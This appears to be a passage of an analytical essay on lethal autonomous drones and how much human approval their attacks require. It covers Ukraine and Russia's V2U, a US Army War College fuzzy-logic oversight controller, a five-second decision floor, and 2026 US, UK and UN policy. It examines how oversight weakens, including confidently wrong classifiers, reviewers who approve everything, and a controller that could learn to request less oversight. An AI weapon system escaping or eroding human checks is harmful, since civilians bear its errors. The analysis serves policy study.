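This is a practical question in the war in Ukraine, because both sides jam each other's drones. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, writing in Salon, describes a Ukrainian attack in November 2025 on what was probably a Russian tank. A person chose the tank, the drone lost its link, and onboard software steered it the rest of the way. One Ukrainian guidance module does this for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A soldier could raise his hands in that time, but a target correctly classified as a tank would not need to be reclassified.

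Drones with such functions are still a small share of the millions that the two armies have used. Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had also used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose its own targets with no radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced the model. McAuliffe is more doubtful about the earlier attack near Bakhmut. The makers of those drones had reportedly programmed them in advance, so it is unclear whether the drones selected the soldiers they killed.

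Russia seems to have gone further with the V2U, which it reportedly first used in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered drones found a small Nvidia computer for recognising objects and choosing among them. The versions recovered late that year no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need to control them. This evidence comes from Russia's enemy, and a drone's parts show what it was built to do rather than how often it has done it. But a drone with no radio has to make its own choices or fly to a point entered before launch, and it would hardly need target-recognition software just to fly to a set point.

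Russian officials say they support human control, by which they mean that people can alter or deactivate a system or restrict what it may attack. They do not insist that anyone verify a target before the strike. On this view, limits set in advance are enough. The later V2Us cannot receive a signal, so nobody can deactivate them, and limits set in advance are the only control available.

### Oversight that varies with confidence and risk

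Fixed limits treat a clear picture and a blurred one alike. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose varying the amount of human checking from one target to the next. They work at the US Army War College and have in mind large battles in which software scans satellite images and finds thousands of targets, many of them vehicles, faster than analysts can check them. Their design uses fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules for categories that shade into one another. It works like this:

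1. The controller takes in two numbers from 0 to 100. One is the software's confidence in the target, say 66. The other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a knob, say at 33.
2. It translates the numbers into words. A confidence of 66 lies midway between "moderate" and "high", so it counts as half of each. A tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate".
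3. It looks up its rules. There are nine, one for each pairing of low, moderate and high. If confidence and tolerance are both low, for instance, people should be involved as much as possible, and if both are high, as little as possible. Four of the rules apply here, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
4. It averages what those rules recommend, counting minimum human involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1.
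5. It picks a level of oversight. An average below 0.25 means minimum oversight, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything in between means moderate.

Suppose the rules assign moderate oversight (0.5) when confidence and tolerance are both moderate, minimum oversight (0) when confidence is high and tolerance is moderate, maximum oversight (1) when confidence is moderate and tolerance is low, and moderate oversight (0.5) when confidence is high and tolerance is low. The average is (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5, so the target gets moderate oversight. Blending the rules lets a small change in confidence shift the average only a little, whereas with a hard cutoff at 66, one extra point could completely change how a target is handled.

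Under maximum oversight, a person checks the software's work at every stage. Under minimum oversight, the software finds the target, picks a weapon and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly troops without human checks. Moderate oversight works the same way as minimum oversight, except that a person steps in if the software's confidence or the risk estimate fails to meet a strict threshold. At all three levels, a person makes the final decision to attack.

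Lowrance and colleagues have designed the controller but leave testing it to future work. Its best feature is the knob for setting acceptable risk, because a commander can say that families are present far more easily than work out what confidence score a detector should reach. Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to accept less risk in a dense city than on open ground.

### When the software is confidently wrong

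Suppose the squad leader turns the knob down to 10, which counts as entirely "low", and the software labels the man with the curtain rod "armed person". If the score is 58, the rules above give his picture maximum oversight. If the score is 97, the picture gets moderate oversight, the score clears the threshold, and nobody looks at the picture until the final decision. The controller therefore removes the earlier check when a wrong label gets a high score, which is when the squad needs it.

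Lowrance and colleagues treat the score as the probability that the label is right, but the earlier evidence on calibration showed that this is often false in unfamiliar surroundings. They do warn that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer may fail on half-hidden ones in winter, and they suggest that analysts regularly check images in which the software found nothing. Those checks will help developers improve the next version of the software, but they won't help a squad using the present version before it opens the door.

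In the house example, suppose the squad leader has a good view and checks as accurately as before, but reviews only the flags with low scores, which include a third of the correct flags.

| Which flags the squad leader reviews | Reviews per house | Approved flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3.6 | 93% |
| Low scores only, when two-thirds of false alarms score low | 1.5 | 86% |
| Low scores only, when one-third of false alarms score low | 1.2 | 80% |
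| None | 0 | 75% |

In the second row, the squad leader does less than half the work and keeps most of the benefit of checking. The third row might describe a dusty house, where the software is more often wrong with high confidence. There the squad leader approves more mistakes and gets fewer requests for review, which makes the house look easier than it is.

The final human decision should catch these errors, but the officer making it may assume that somebody has already checked a target that passed every earlier stage. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a later version of the controller could learn how much oversight to ask for, with a reward or penalty depending on whether people had to correct its past decisions. That would be dangerous if people were approving everything, because the controller would never be corrected and would learn to ask for less oversight.

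A better safeguard is to make the level of oversight depend on facts other than the classifier's own score. The design can accept more inputs, so an unusual-looking image, a dark room or a report of children in the house could each trigger a human check even when the classifier's score is high.

### A minimum time to decide

Another proposal is to guarantee people time to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it. The rule would not apply to systems that stop incoming rockets and shells. Some of these systems have to fire within milliseconds.

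The figure rests on research in other fields. Drivers who take back control from a self-driving car need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of the road, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. In studies of how soldiers tell friend from foe, position reports that arrived about ten seconds late made identification markedly worse. Viteznik sets the floor between these two findings.

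The driving studies are a reasonable guide to how fast people can take in a scene, although a driver is already facing the right way and a squad leader may have six screens to choose from. The ten-second figure is less relevant because it measures the harm done by old information, and a squad leader who watches live video for ten seconds keeps getting new information.

Viteznik's main military example is the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. She writes that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but Britain's Ministry of Defence reported a minute. If the ministry is right, the Patriot crew had twelve times the proposed five-second minimum and still killed two airmen, so lack of time was not the main problem. Viteznik concedes that five seconds would not have been enough to fix what went wrong.

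For a squad leader with six drones, the rule has a simpler flaw because the five seconds start when the machine makes its recommendation, even if nobody has looked at it yet. On the earlier assumptions about alerts and reviews, 71 percent of alerts would still be unopened when the time ran out, and the squad leader would have finished reviewing only 12 percent. With a single drone, the squad leader would still finish only 42 percent in time. A useful rule would start the clock when somebody opens the picture. It would also require the drone to hold fire if nobody answers, because otherwise it could attack once the five seconds ran out.

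### Whether a pause hands the enemy an advantage

The usual objection to any such pause is that an enemy without one will act faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that a long delay could give China or Russia an edge, but replies that slow networks already delay American systems and that five seconds would do little harm. That holds when the target is a command post but not when it is a missile, which is why the proposal exempts missile defence.

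In the house, the enemy is three people with rifles, and the distance to the door matters more than either side's machines. If a drone finds the man in the bedroom 20 seconds before the first soldier gets there, a five-second pause does the squad no harm. If the soldier is already in the doorway, the man could cross the room before the pause ends. But the rule would delay only attacks that a machine recommends, and the soldier could still fire in self-defence. The pause would lead to a death only if nothing but an armed drone could have stopped the fighter in time.

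Waivers are the weak point because commanders will want to waive the floor when they are under the most pressure, which is also when people are most inclined to accept the machine's classifications without question. A waiver that requires a written reason before the mission would be harder to abuse than one a commander can grant by radio during it.

### The case for removing the approval step

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, argues that the approval step itself has become the problem, because AI can cut the time for observing and analysing almost to zero while people still take as long as ever to decide. Reviewers who redo the machine's work give up most of its speed, but if they don't redo it, their review loses most of its purpose. A reviewer who approves everything adds delay without making the system safer. The article makes this case mainly for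 computer security, where mistakes seldom kill anyone. For lethal attacks, it says that armies lack the test results to justify trusting the machines, and that they should either make the human check real, by slowing the system or narrowing its job, or admit that the system is autonomous and design the controls to match.

A second article in The Cipher Brief begins with the dangers to Ukrainian soldiers. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation, and front-line units are at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. The number of targets adds to the strain. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, and people still have to validate them. Ukraine uses the Octopus interceptor against mass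 drone attacks, and it shoots down incoming drones without human approval for each one. Waiting for approval could lead to more deaths, including among civilians.

These arguments are strong where they apply, but they do not all support the same conclusion. The danger to operators is a reason to move them further away. Ukraine is trying to do this and aims in the near term to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. In late 2025, its armed ground robots held positions for 45 days under remote control. Moving operators away does not require removing the person who approves an attack. Only jamming does, because a distant operator cannot approve anything without a link. The Octopus intercepts other drones, so its mistakes usually destroy a machine rather than kill a person.

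Much also depends on who is in the area. On a stretch of front line with 99 enemy soldiers and one civilian, the same software, with the same error rates as in the house, would flag an average of 89.1 soldiers and 0.1 civilians. Its flags would be right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent in the house. Some of those soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the software would not detect this. But whoever chose the area has already made most of the moral decision, which nobody can do in advance for a house with a family in it.

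The drone's labels are least reliable in the house, where speed matters more than it does in the field. That need for speed is the best argument for letting a drone attack there on its own. But a squad can get much of the same speed by letting unarmed drones warn the soldiers immediately, without approval, and leaving the decision to shoot to the soldier at the door. That soldier may be killed while deciding. An armed drone might sometimes prevent that death, but with this software, one in four of the people it killed to do so would not be fighters.

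### The rules in December 2026

American policy has never required a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09, which leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined, lets supervised weapons defend bases and vehicles without approval against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It also relies on limits set in advance, so a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.

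A presidential order of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thinks the order could lead to a major change in policy. The order mainly aims to speed up adoption, but it also calls for military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone that loses contact behind a wall does not meet that definition until contact is restored.

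Military doctrine is moving toward less human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and has not released. In the guidance, the Pentagon foresees AI starting actions while people monitor, and says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement about current practice does not necessarily contradict the guidance, which describes the future.

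Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have human involvement appropriate to the context. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that defence officials were debating whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop. That argument is incomplete because an enemy's indifference to civilians does not improve a British drone's ability to recognise them.

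No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary law of war applies to them. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members spent years on preliminary work. According to a UN (2025) document, the expert group's earlier task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN meeting. Human control had been one of the harder subjects. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported on a discussion of the draft early that year. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that is unpredictable or does not allow meaningful human control, and some participants complained that agreed wording on predictability and reliability had disappeared.

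On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years, this time to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee vote the month before. Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

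The Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. Under that ban, no drone could attack the man in the bedroom on its own, however accurate its software. If a rule required only appropriate human judgment, the squad leader's army would decide whether a one-minute limit and a cap of one attack, set before anyone had seen the man, met that standard.
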